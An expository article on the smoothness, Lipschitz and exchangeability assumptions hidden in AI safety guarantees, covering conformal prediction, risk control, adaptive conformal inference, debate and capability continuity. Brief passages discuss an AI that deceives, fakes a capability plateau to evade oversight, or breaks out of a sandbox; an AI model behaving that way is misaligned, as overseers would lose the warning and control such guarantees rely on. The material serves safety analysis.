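# Hidden smoothness and regularity assumptions behind AI safety guarantees

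## What a smoothness assumption is and how it enters a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement, backed by a proof or a statistical argument, that the system will stay within some limit of harm. The limit may be absolute (a robot arm never enters a marked zone) or a rate (a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in ten thousand conversations). Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so most guarantees extend from checked cases to unchecked ones. Many do this with a smoothness assumption, which limits how much an outcome can change when the input, time, task, weights or scale changes slightly.

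Older branches of engineering could take that premise for granted. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains that continuous functions describe an analog device within its operating range, so "Small changes in inputs will always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs." Parnas argues that the mathematics of continuous functions does not help to verify software, which has an enormous number of separate states and is described by functions that are not continuous. A neural network has features of both. Its internal arithmetic is mostly continuous, but a language model reads and picks whole words, and an agent built on one runs commands that either execute or don't.

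### Premises, quantifier, conclusion

Any guarantee has three parts: a conclusion, a quantifier and a premise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a simple example, in which an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and the developer infers that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That failure rate is the conclusion. The quantifier is "on average, over miles", which is much weaker than "on every mile". The premise is that future driving conditions will resemble those in the test. This can stop being true without anyone noticing, since people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

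A guarantee that covers every case is easy to confuse with one that holds with some probability. Formal verification covers every case inside an explicitly specified model. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers containing the true one at a chosen rate, gives a probability under an assumption about the data. Neither guarantee implies the other, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, rejects ranking mathematical proof above statistics.

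Extending a guarantee to more cases can require an extra assumption. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a limit result in which a trained predictor, with enough compute, approaches an ideal Bayesian one, and a system with a safeguard built on it inherits the ideal's safety, if the ideal is safe. The paper adds another named hypothesis to extend safety to every step of training, so that no intermediate predictor is dangerous, and notes that readers who doubt this hypothesis can still rely on the limit result. Few guarantees state their assumptions this openly. Even a finished proof depends on assumptions, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted proof covers the deployed system, including that the verifier accepts only real proofs.

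When a safety guarantee depends on smoothness, that premise is usually unnamed. For example, "the test inputs were representative" often means that deployment inputs are close to the tested ones and that the system behaves much the same on close inputs. The second of these claims is the smoothness assumption.

### Continuity, Lipschitz constants and change over time

A function f is continuous at x if the change in its output can be kept below any positive bound by making the change in its input small enough. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(y) − f(x)| < ε whenever |y − x| < δ. The definition sets no minimum for δ, so a continuous function can climb from 0 to 1 when its input changes by only a billionth. A tester therefore can't infer from continuity alone how a function behaves at an untested point, even one very close to a tested point.

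The Lipschitz condition puts a numerical limit on how fast a function's output can change. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) gives the standard form, in which f has Lipschitz bound K if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant, L. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, or the steepest slope anywhere. A road with L = 0.1 never rises more than ten centimetres per metre, while a step has no finite L. Parnas's "correspondingly small changes" amount to a Lipschitz condition with a modest L, which is a stronger requirement than continuity.

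When a data distribution changes, the usual measure of the change is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. It is defined as TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. This distance bounds how much a system's failure rate can change. If a system fails on 1% of inputs drawn from P, and TV(P, Q) = 0.2, it fails on at most 21% of inputs drawn from Q.

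Drift is gradual change in a distribution over time. If P_t is the distribution on day t, then drift at a rate of at most d means that the total variation distance TV(P_t, P_{t+1}) is at most d for every t. In the worst case, the daily changes add up, so at d = 0.001 the distribution can move by 0.1 in a hundred days. A change point is a moment when the distribution changes abruptly from P to a clearly different Q, which the data follow from then on. A change point can move the distribution by the same 0.1 overnight, which violates the assumption of slow drift even if the bound holds on every other day.

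### What is supposed to change gradually

The x in this condition can stand for very different things. Newhouse and colleagues distinguish input certificates, which limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes, from weight certificates, which limit how much the output changes when the network's parameters change. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies the condition to parameters. Its gate certifies a modified system as safe if the new parameters fall inside a ball whose size depends on a Lipschitz constant, L. The radius of such a ball is the safety margin divided by L, so a margin of 0.02 and an L of 4 allow a radius of 0.005.

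*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own, takes x to be a whole agent or a sequence of actions. It makes what it calls a "minimal assumption", that acceptability is 1-Lipschitz under some measure of similarity, and adds that redefining distance can turn any L into 1. That is true, but somebody still has to decide how far apart two agents are, so the difficulty only moves into the measure of distance. The paper warns that real-world safety does not always follow from such models.

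A smoothness assumption can also be about AI capability. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches an informal theorem about an AI whose goal is to be shut down. Developers keep the AI in a sandbox, and if it breaks out and presses a shutdown button, they stop building anything stronger. The conclusion is that they never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. One premise is that they will first try, and finish evaluating, an AI that is strong enough to break out but too weak to be dangerous. According to the paper, this means there are no large instantaneous jumps in capability.

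In debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, the quantity that varies is human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the judge checks one step of a long computation instead of all T steps. But errors of order 1/T in predicting each human answer can add up to a large error at the end. The paper therefore explicitly assumes that if no human answer's probability of "yes" shifts by more than some amount, the probability of the final "yes" shifts by less than K times that amount. (For yes-or-no answers, this shift in probability is the total variation distance.) Every T-step computation satisfies this condition for some K of order T, but the number of human judgements grows as K², so the assumption reduces the judge's work only when K is much smaller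 than √T, which means well under 1,000 for a million steps.

The exact wording of such a premise can decide whether a theorem is true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) requires arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may flip with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all studies must be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. With ε = 1/4, the conclusion can therefore flip with probability 1, so ρ = 4. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities where it needed marginal ones, and its main theorem was wrong; three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. In the corrected version, an honest critic can still beat a false argument when stability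 fails, but the protocol is less useful because it also rejects some true arguments.

### Ten tests on a line

Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes the situation a system faces, say how hard it is raining on a self-driving car. A team tests ten settings, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and measures a 1% risk of failure at each. The settings are 0.1 apart, so no situation lies more than 0.05 from a tested one. If risk has Lipschitz constant L, then everywhere

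risk ≤ 1% + 0.05 · L.

The same ten measurements give a bound of 3.5% if L = 0.5, 11% if L = 2, and 101% if L = 20. Every system satisfies the 101% bound, including one that always fails somewhere between the tests.

In one dimension, more testing can bring the bound for L = 20 back to 3.5%, but the team needs 400 settings instead of ten. In ten dimensions (rain, light, speed, tyre wear and so on), even the original grid of ten settings per dimension takes 10¹⁰ tests, or 27 years at a million a day. On that grid, the 3.5% bound for L = 0.5 holds only if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. In straight-line distance, the corner of a ten-dimensional cell is 0.16 from its centre, and the bound rises to 8.9%.

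*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule. The safety condition is written as a function that is zero or less at safe states, and samples are chosen so that every possible state lies within a radius ϱ of one of them. If the function has Lipschitz constant L and its largest value at the samples is μ*, then the condition holds at every state whenever μ* + Lϱ ≤ 0. Without L, independent random samples support a weaker guarantee that, with high confidence, the condition fails on at most a small share of states. For a share of 1%, a one-in-ten-billion chance of being wrong and ten variables to optimise, the survey's formula requires 6,606 samples, whatever the dimension of the state space. That is far fewer than 10¹⁰, but the rare, critical failures may lie in the remaining 1%, which is why Samari and colleagues turn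 to Lipschitz conditions.

### When nobody knows L

Test results cannot supply the missing constant. The team's ten readings are all 1%, so the steepest slope in the data is zero, but a line with a spike to 100% at 0.50 fits them as perfectly as a flat line does. Keslin (2026) makes the general point in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that L is a supremum over the whole space, so the data give only a lower confidence bound on L unless someone samples every point. That bound approaches the true value as samples accumulate and can serve as an estimate, but a safety argument needs an upper bound after finitely many tests.

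The same difficulty arises in search and learning problems. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) describes an algorithm that uses the smallest L consistent with the data so far. It works well in practice, but its guarantee is only asymptotic. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proved that, without further assumptions, no method that isn't given the smoothness can always match the best rate achievable by one that is.

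So L has to come from outside the tests, from physics or from the way the system is built. Newhouse and colleagues tried the second approach by training transformers with a limit on L. A trained network's exact constant is hard to compute, so they combined bounds for its components by multiplication and addition, which gives a valid but loose upper bound. Their transformer with a bound below 10 predicted internet text with 21.2% accuracy, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. That network's true constant is probably far smaller, because its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, but this inference again relies on a sample.

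*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives a global safety bound from Lipschitz constants that it assumes to exist, but at deployment it estimates them locally. The theorem is about the true constants, not the estimates the controller uses. When a constant L is unknown, the theorem gives only a conditional statement for each possible value of L, and the tests do not show which one applies.

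### Steps and steep slopes

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, applied this vocabulary to the course of AI development in a 2022 essay, *Continuity Assumptions*. Kulveit contrasts a true step, which has nothing between its lower and upper level, with a slope steep enough to look like a step from a distance. A slope passes through systems "somewhere in between", such as an AI that has begun to deceive but is still bad at it. Developers who run deception tests throughout training would then see the scores climb and could pause, whereas a true step would give them no warning. Kulveit thinks much of the disagreement about AI safety comes from whether people picture a step or a slope, and adds that continuity does not imply safety.

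One commenter replied with the example of a system that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress is continuous but seems to bring none of the benefits of continuity. Kulveit answered that a developer with fast enough oversight could still stop partway. Another reader doubted this, since a misaligned system might fake a plateau. A third observed that a continuous change is equivalent to a jump once it happens faster than people can notice and respond.

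That last remark seems right, and it fits in one line. Say a measured quantity rises by at most r per day, tests come every Δ days, a response takes τ days to work, and the alarm level sits a margin m below the danger level. In the worst case the quantity crosses the alarm level just after a test. It climbs rΔ before the next test and rτ before the response takes hold, so oversight is in time only if

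r · (Δ + τ) < m.

With a margin of 30 points, monthly tests and a 60-day response, the fastest tolerable rise is a third of a point a day. If the quantity climbs 50 points in 24 hours, testing and response together have to fit into 14.4 hours. This is the grid inequality again, with time in place of distance. An instantaneous step of size J adds J to the left-hand side. No testing schedule can protect against a step larger than the margin, though a smaller one may do no harm. Because developers release models one at a time, there is always some J, and what matters is its size.

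Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what it is plotted against. Kulveit notes that the jump from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, two game-playing systems, looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort than against calendar time. People responding to AI progress need time to act, so a curve that is smooth in training compute helps them little if a developer can buy ten times the compute in a month.

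### What "distribution-free" leaves in

Some guarantees do not need L. Their literature calls them distribution-free, but they still depend on assumptions about how the data are drawn. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to control systems, states that coverage holds "without requiring any assumption on the data distribution besides exchangeability". Exchangeability means that the data are equally likely in any order. The data may follow any distribution, but the new case must come from the same one as the old cases. The random-sample result in Samari and colleagues is distribution-free in the same sense and requires independent draws from a single source.

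*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds the caveat that coverage is an average over cases. A method with 95% coverage may be right for everyone in nine-tenths of the population and for only half of the remaining tenth. Specialists, too, can lose track of such conditions. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) used a simple construction to show that a long-accepted condition does not guarantee the validity of one standard form of conformal prediction, and supplied a condition that does.

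## Coverage guarantees that need future data to resemble past data

Conformal prediction produces sets of possible answers and guarantees their coverage, the rate at which they contain the true answer. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, as long as the next case is exchangeable with the earlier ones. When it isn't, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how gradually the data change.

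### Split conformal prediction on nine questions

Suppose a language model answers four-option medical questions, and a clinic wants a set of options that contains the correct one at least 80% of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest method, split conformal prediction. The developer sets aside some labelled questions that played no part in training. They form the calibration set, which has nine questions in this example. Each gets a score that measures how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. In ascending order, the nine scores are

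0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.92.

For n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 0.8 · 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.04, the set contains the first two. With only three calibration questions, the formula would give position 4, but there would be only three scores. The threshold would then be infinite, and every set would contain all four options.

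The proof of coverage ranks the score of the new question's correct answer together with the nine old scores. If the ten questions are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, so it is among the eight lowest with probability 8/10. In that case, at most seven old scores lie below it, so it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, 0.70, and the correct answer is in the set. With n old scores, the probability that the set contains the correct answer is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

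This proof uses exchangeability only once, to show that every rank is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are equally likely in any order, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable cases can depend on each other. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no outcomes that disagree three times out of four, which are exchangeable because swapping them doesn't change the probabilities.

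A sudden, lasting change in the data violates the condition. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of a website's daily visitors, calibrated on January to November. On December 1 a viral video permanently triples the traffic. The forecasts are now far too low, so each day's error ranks near the top of the calibration errors instead of being equally likely to take any rank. According to the review, such a change in the distribution is the serious problem, while dependence between neighbouring days does little harm if it fades quickly and the distribution stays the same.

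### From coverage to expected harm

A safety team may care less about prediction sets than about how much harm gets through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that never rises as a setting λ becomes more cautious. Take a filter that blocks a chatbot's replies, where λ is its strictness. The loss for a conversation is 1 if an unsafe reply gets through and 0 otherwise. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss over n calibration conversations and B the largest possible loss, here 1. The rule picks the least strict λ for which

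n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 conversations and a budget α of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine unsafe replies in calibration. The term B/(n + 1) counts the next conversation as if it were certain to go wrong. The theorem then bounds the expected loss on that conversation by α.

Suppose a hypothetical team could see all 1,000 conversations, including the next one, and chose the least strict setting with an average loss of at most α. Their choice would not depend on the order of the conversations. By exchangeability, the next conversation is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss under that setting is the average, which is at most α. The real team can't see the next conversation, so they assume its loss is the worst possible and choose a setting at least as strict. Since a stricter filter never lets more harm through, the expected loss under their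 setting is also at most α.

That last step fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss, for instance if it makes the chatbot rewrite its replies and some rewrites are worse. The paper shows that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers such situations by assuming that the calibration procedure is stable, a smoothness assumption that limits how much the outcome can change when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data.

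In tests of the theorem, the measured risk tends to be very close to the chosen limit. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied risk control to medical images with a 10% limit on missed tumour pixels, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%. But a random split makes calibration and test cases exchangeable by construction, so the result confirms the mathematics without showing how well a filter calibrated today will work on next month's data.

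### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the damage. Their method gives each old case a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, usually lower for older cases, and takes a weighted quantile of the scores. The coverage gap is the shortfall below 1 − α, and it satisfies

coverage gap ≤ Σ w_i · d_TV(Z, Z^i) / (1 + Σ w_i),

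where both sums run over the n old cases. Z is the whole sequence of old cases followed by the new one, each case being an input with its correct answer. Z^i is the same sequence after the new case and case i have traded places, and d_TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sequences. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of the new case. If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution, so the gap is zero whatever the weights. Setting every weight to 1 gives the bound for ordinary conformal prediction.

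The inequality holds for any data, but it is useful only if its right-hand side is small. Barber and colleagues write that anyone who uses the method is "implicitly assuming that this weighted sum of total variation terms is small". They leave open whether a user could check this assumption from the data.

Let the weights be 0.98^k, where k is the age of a case and the most recent one has age 1. With a long history, the denominator is about 50, so the method relies on the equivalent of about fifty cases. Suppose first that the cases are independent and their distribution drifts by at most ε per observation, so that the distribution of a case of age k is within kε of the new one's. Barber and colleagues call this a Lipschitz-type condition, and ε plays the role of L, with time as the input. The coverage gap is then at most 2ε/(1 − 0.98), or 100ε. At ε = 0.0001, a method with a 90% target has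 at least 89% coverage.

Suppose the distribution changes completely at one moment, so that every case before the change is at distance 1 and every later case is at distance 0. If k is now the number of observations since the change, the gap is at most 0.98^k. The table compares this bound with the one for equal weights on the latest 1,000 cases, which is (1,000 − k)/1,001.

| Observations since the change | Largest loss with weights 0.98^k | Largest loss with equal weights |
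|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 points | 100 points |
| 50 | 36 points | 95 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 90 points |
| 200 | 1.8 points | 80 points |

Right after the change, a nominal 90% coverage guarantee drops to zero, and after 50 new observations it is still only about 54%. A complete change spread evenly over 10,000 observations, a drift of ε = 0.0001 per observation, would never have lowered the guarantee by more than one percentage point.

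Faster forgetting would shorten the recovery, but it can make the prediction sets uninformative. The new case's score is unknown, so the method counts it as infinite. With weights of 0.9^k, that score carries more than 10% of the total weight, so at a 90% target every prediction set contains every possible answer. A guarantee against rare failures requires a much longer memory. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the total weight has to reach 1,000, which requires a decay factor above 0.999. After a complete change, the bound on the coverage loss then takes at least 6,900 new observations to fall to 0.1 percentage points. Under drift, ε has to stay below one in two million to keep the loss that small.

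These are worst cases, and measured losses are usually smaller. Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations with two abrupt changes and a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 83.5% coverage, with steep drops after each change, and weights of 0.99^k raised the average to 88.4%. On Australian electricity records, the ordinary method covered 85.2% in the original order and 89.9% after shuffling. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that a language model calibrated on grade-school mathematics kept coverage well above the total variation bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results are reassuring about typical shifts, but a safety case that relies on them rests on past performance rather than a proven guarantee.

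For a chatbot, a past prompt's topic may matter more than its age. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore weights past prompts by their similarity to the current one. It assumes that the distribution of risk changes by at most Λ times the distance between two prompts. The extra error is then at most 2Λ times the weighted average distance from the past prompts to the current one. Anyone can compute that distance, but the method does not estimate Λ, and Opoku and Banahene call the bound "not a computable certificate". In tests that included toxic text, similarity weights brought no consistent gain over a simple window of recent prompts. Both versions used adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the target after every error, and this adjustment kept the long-run error rate on target.

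### A valid average over a failing group

All of these guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over all cases, so a small group can have much lower coverage. Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement that the rate hold within each group g. Formally, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X in g) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the prediction set for input X.

The group can also be a part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) looks at AI agents that call software tools, for example to pay an invoice. Suppose the call has twenty fields, and the agent gets the account number wrong 30% of the time and each other field wrong 0.5% of the time. The average error per field is just under 2%, but 30% of the payments go to the wrong account. The paper's remedy is to calibrate each type of field separately.

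A coverage guarantee can fail when the mix of cases changes after calibration. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let small models answer school science questions only when they were confident enough. They chose the confidence threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the given answers would be wrong. Easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the calibration data, but half of the test questions were hard. With the model Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of 500 trials, although the mean error rate over all trials was 9.9%. The same method exceeded the limit in 11% of trials without the shift, so the shift doesn't explain all of the failures. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced the 47% to zero.

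The experiment's difficulty levels came from the same confidence scores that the threshold used, which might have biased the result. Salem and colleagues repeated it using a different model to judge difficulty, and the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more data and leaves more questions unanswered. A group with 25 calibration answers is too small to certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, even if all 25 are correct. A version that certifies all groups at once had no violations on the unshifted data, but Qwen3-4B then answered 48% of the questions instead of 85%. A developer also can't keep splitting groups until each input has its own guarantee. When inputs vary continuously, no two cases have the same input, and Angelopoulos and colleagues include an impossibility result for this setting. The developer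 can pool nearby inputs instead, but must then assume that the system errs about equally often on similar inputs.

### The same questions, a changed system

The rank argument applies to scores, and a score depends on the system as well as the question. A developer can therefore break exchangeability by changing the system, even if the users and the world stay the same.

Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B's threshold for answering using a default prompt template, the fixed text around each question. With that template, the model answered 87% of the questions and 7.3% of its answers were wrong, within the 10% error budget. They then kept the threshold but switched to a template that asked for explicit reasoning steps. The error rate rose to 20.3%, while the share of questions answered fell to 67%. An operator who tracked only how often the model declined would have thought it had become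 more careful. Recalibrating on examples with the new template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

A third template, written in formal academic language, had little effect. The error rate was 7.8%, and recalibration changed nothing. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, so the exact figures may differ elsewhere. But all three templates posed the same questions, and finding out which edit was harmless required labelled examples.

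Changing a model's settings can do as much damage, even when the prompt stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models, varying only quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory) and temperature (which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities). In the clinic example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the four probabilities and rescales them, so that 0.50 and 0.32 become 0.67 and 0.27. The second option is now below the cut-off of 0.30, so the set excludes it even if it is the correct answer.

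On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, coverage was 90.2% against a 90% target when the settings matched those used in calibration. When they differed, coverage averaged 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% for the worst choice of calibration settings. The effect was much smaller on other benchmarks and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that would predict the size of the loss, so developers have little basis for assuming that a small change in settings will cause only a small loss. Calibrating once for every setting and using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, but it made the prediction sets larger and works only for settings the developer included.

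Changing the task weakens the guarantee even more. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's average error was above the target. With the threshold fixed, error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. These failures are partly due to the new task, since no threshold can meet such a target unless the model declines some questions.

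### Weights for a known shift

If a developer knows exactly how the inputs have shifted, reweighting the calibration data can restore the full guarantee. The standard condition is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. The weight of a calibration case x is then the likelihood ratio, w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), which measures how much more or less common such inputs have become. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions were in English and 20% in Spanish, but the two languages are equally common in deployment. Each English case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each Spanish case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that risk control with these weights keeps the expected loss within α. This result doesn't require the shift to be smooth, but the old data must include every kind of input that the new data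 contain.

A developer can find the ratio for two languages by counting, but has to estimate it for free-form prompts. Lou and Luo (2026) point out in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* that the existing guarantees assume the ratio is known exactly. They prove bounds for when it is estimated. These bounds depend on the error in the weights and on any change in the relation between inputs and answers. Failure rates in their experiments stayed close to the target. But to get a number from the bounds, a developer needs a limit on both quantities, and checking the second requires labelled cases from deployment.

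*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more practical problem. Prompts vary in so many ways that the estimated ratio can be very uneven, giving a few cases most of the weight. The prediction set may then grow to include every possible output, which satisfies the coverage guarantee but makes the set useless.

Weighting by likelihood ratios allows large shifts but requires exact knowledge of them. Barber and colleagues instead use fixed weights, which need no model of the shift and lose no coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. However, this method protects only against shifts that are small under the chosen weights.

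Neither kind of knowledge about the inputs helps when the system itself has changed. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this point about an attack in which pressure from other participants in a conversation changes a model's answers. The questions are the same in calibration and in use, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every question and reweighting leaves the threshold unchanged. The same holds if only the model's temperature setting changes.

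## Coverage averaged over time without assumptions about the data

Unlike the weighted methods, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) does not require knowing how the data have shifted. After each prediction, the operator compares the prediction set with the true answer and adjusts the threshold for the next one. The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses, but it applies only to coverage averaged over time.

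### The update and its proof

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the method. They adjusted the error rate used to compute the threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, analysed a simpler version that moves the threshold directly. As in split conformal prediction, the set at time t contains every answer whose score is at most q_t. Let e_t be 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 if it contains it. With a target miss rate α and a step size η, the next threshold is

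q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α).

A miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α), which makes the next set larger, and a success lowers it by ηα. At α = 0.1, one miss raises it as much as nine successes lower it, so the threshold stays level only if one set in ten misses.

The proof is short. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and B, and so does the first threshold. Once the threshold reaches B, the set contains every answer, so the next step is downward. The threshold can therefore overshoot B by less than η. Below 0 the set is empty and certain to miss, so the next step is upward. When all the updates from 1 to T are added together, the thresholds in between cancel, leaving

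q_{T+1} − q_1 = η · Σ(e_t − α).

The sum on the right is the number of misses in excess of αT. The left-hand side is at most B + η, so there are never more than (B + η)/η excess misses. The same argument, which doesn't use probability, limits the shortfall, so the observed miss rate is within (B + η)/(ηT) of α.

It does need the bound B. If a language model's score is 1 minus the probability of an answer, B is 1, but scores based on forecast errors can keep growing. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) considers scores that may grow as fast as D · t^q. With a constant step size η and a starting threshold of 0, the paper's bound on the error in the long-run miss rate is (D · T^q/η + 1)/T, which no longer shrinks once q reaches 1. The paper's own algorithm has no step size, and its long-run coverage approaches the target under any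 polynomial growth.

The operator also has to learn the true answer after every prediction, but a hospital may confirm a diagnosis weeks later, and a chatbot's operator may never hear that an answer was wrong. If the operator counts unreported misses as successes, the threshold keeps falling. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, it drops from 1 to 0 in 200 predictions if nobody reports a miss. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that must request the true answer to see it.

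### Sixteen misses in a row

With B = 1, η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the bound allows (1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 21 excess misses, so there are at most 121 misses in 1,000 predictions and 10,021 in 100,000. The miss rate over 100,000 predictions is therefore at most 10.021%, against a target of 10%, which leaves little room to improve the long-run rate.

Suppose the threshold has settled at 0.3 when the data change abruptly, and every correct answer now gets a score of 1. Each miss raises the threshold by 0.045, so it is still only 0.975 after 15 misses and passes 1 after the sixteenth. The guarantee holds throughout, even though, if the sets are lists of possible diagnoses, sixteen patients in a row get a list that omits their illness.

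If the old conditions return and every score is 0.3 again, the threshold takes 144 successes to fall back to 0.3. The ​cycle has 160 predictions and 16 misses, a miss rate of exactly 10%, and an adversary could repeat it forever without changing the average. The 144 oversized lists bring the miss rate down to 10%, but they don't help the 16 patients whose predictions missed. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object that "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred" when discussing a hospital whose contract caps flagged answers at 5% of those released, at every moment.

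A larger step shortens the run. With η = 0.5, the bound is three excess misses, and the climb from 0.3 takes only two. But every miss then moves the threshold by 0.45, almost half its range, so the sets swing between far too small and far too large even if the data never change. In Gibbs and Candès's theory, the best step size grows with the square root of the rate of change, which nobody knows in advance.

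ACI can work well with a reasonable step size. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of twelve stocks and plotted coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. They show four stocks in detail, chosen because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. One was Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, ACI's coverage varied no more than it would have if misses were independent and occurred at a steady 10% rate. ACI also did well on the other eight. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, later ran several step sizes in parallel and favoured whichever had performed best recently. This lets the threshold move faster after an abrupt change, but only once some misses have occurred.

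### Meeting the average with uninformative sets

A predictor can reach 90% coverage without looking at the data. It gives nine sets that each contain every possible answer, then an empty one, and repeats. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) state formally in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that for any target miscoverage rate α up to 1/2, some algorithm issues only empty or all-inclusive sets and still matches the target exactly in the long run. Long-run coverage alone therefore can't show that a system's sets carry any information about its uncertainty.

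ACI has this problem too. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, with a constant step, a fixed score and a rational α, the chance of covering the next answer both falls to 0 and rises to 1 infinitely often, even if all the data are independent draws from one distribution. These extremes may be rare, but the threshold never settles. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge a related criticism, first made by Bastani and colleagues, that ACI's average coverage may be good because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

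One remedy is to shrink the steps over time. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that if η_t is proportional to t^(−1/2 − ε) for a small positive ε, the threshold converges to the correct value on stable data, provided that value is unique. The long-run guarantee still holds in a weaker form, but a late jump becomes more dangerous. With steps of t^(−0.6), the step at the 10,000th prediction is about 0.004, and the threshold can take almost 200 consecutive misses to climb from 0.3 to 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the operator to reset the step to a larger value after a suspected shift, and the long-run error still vanishes if resets are rare enough, but the operator has to notice the shift first.

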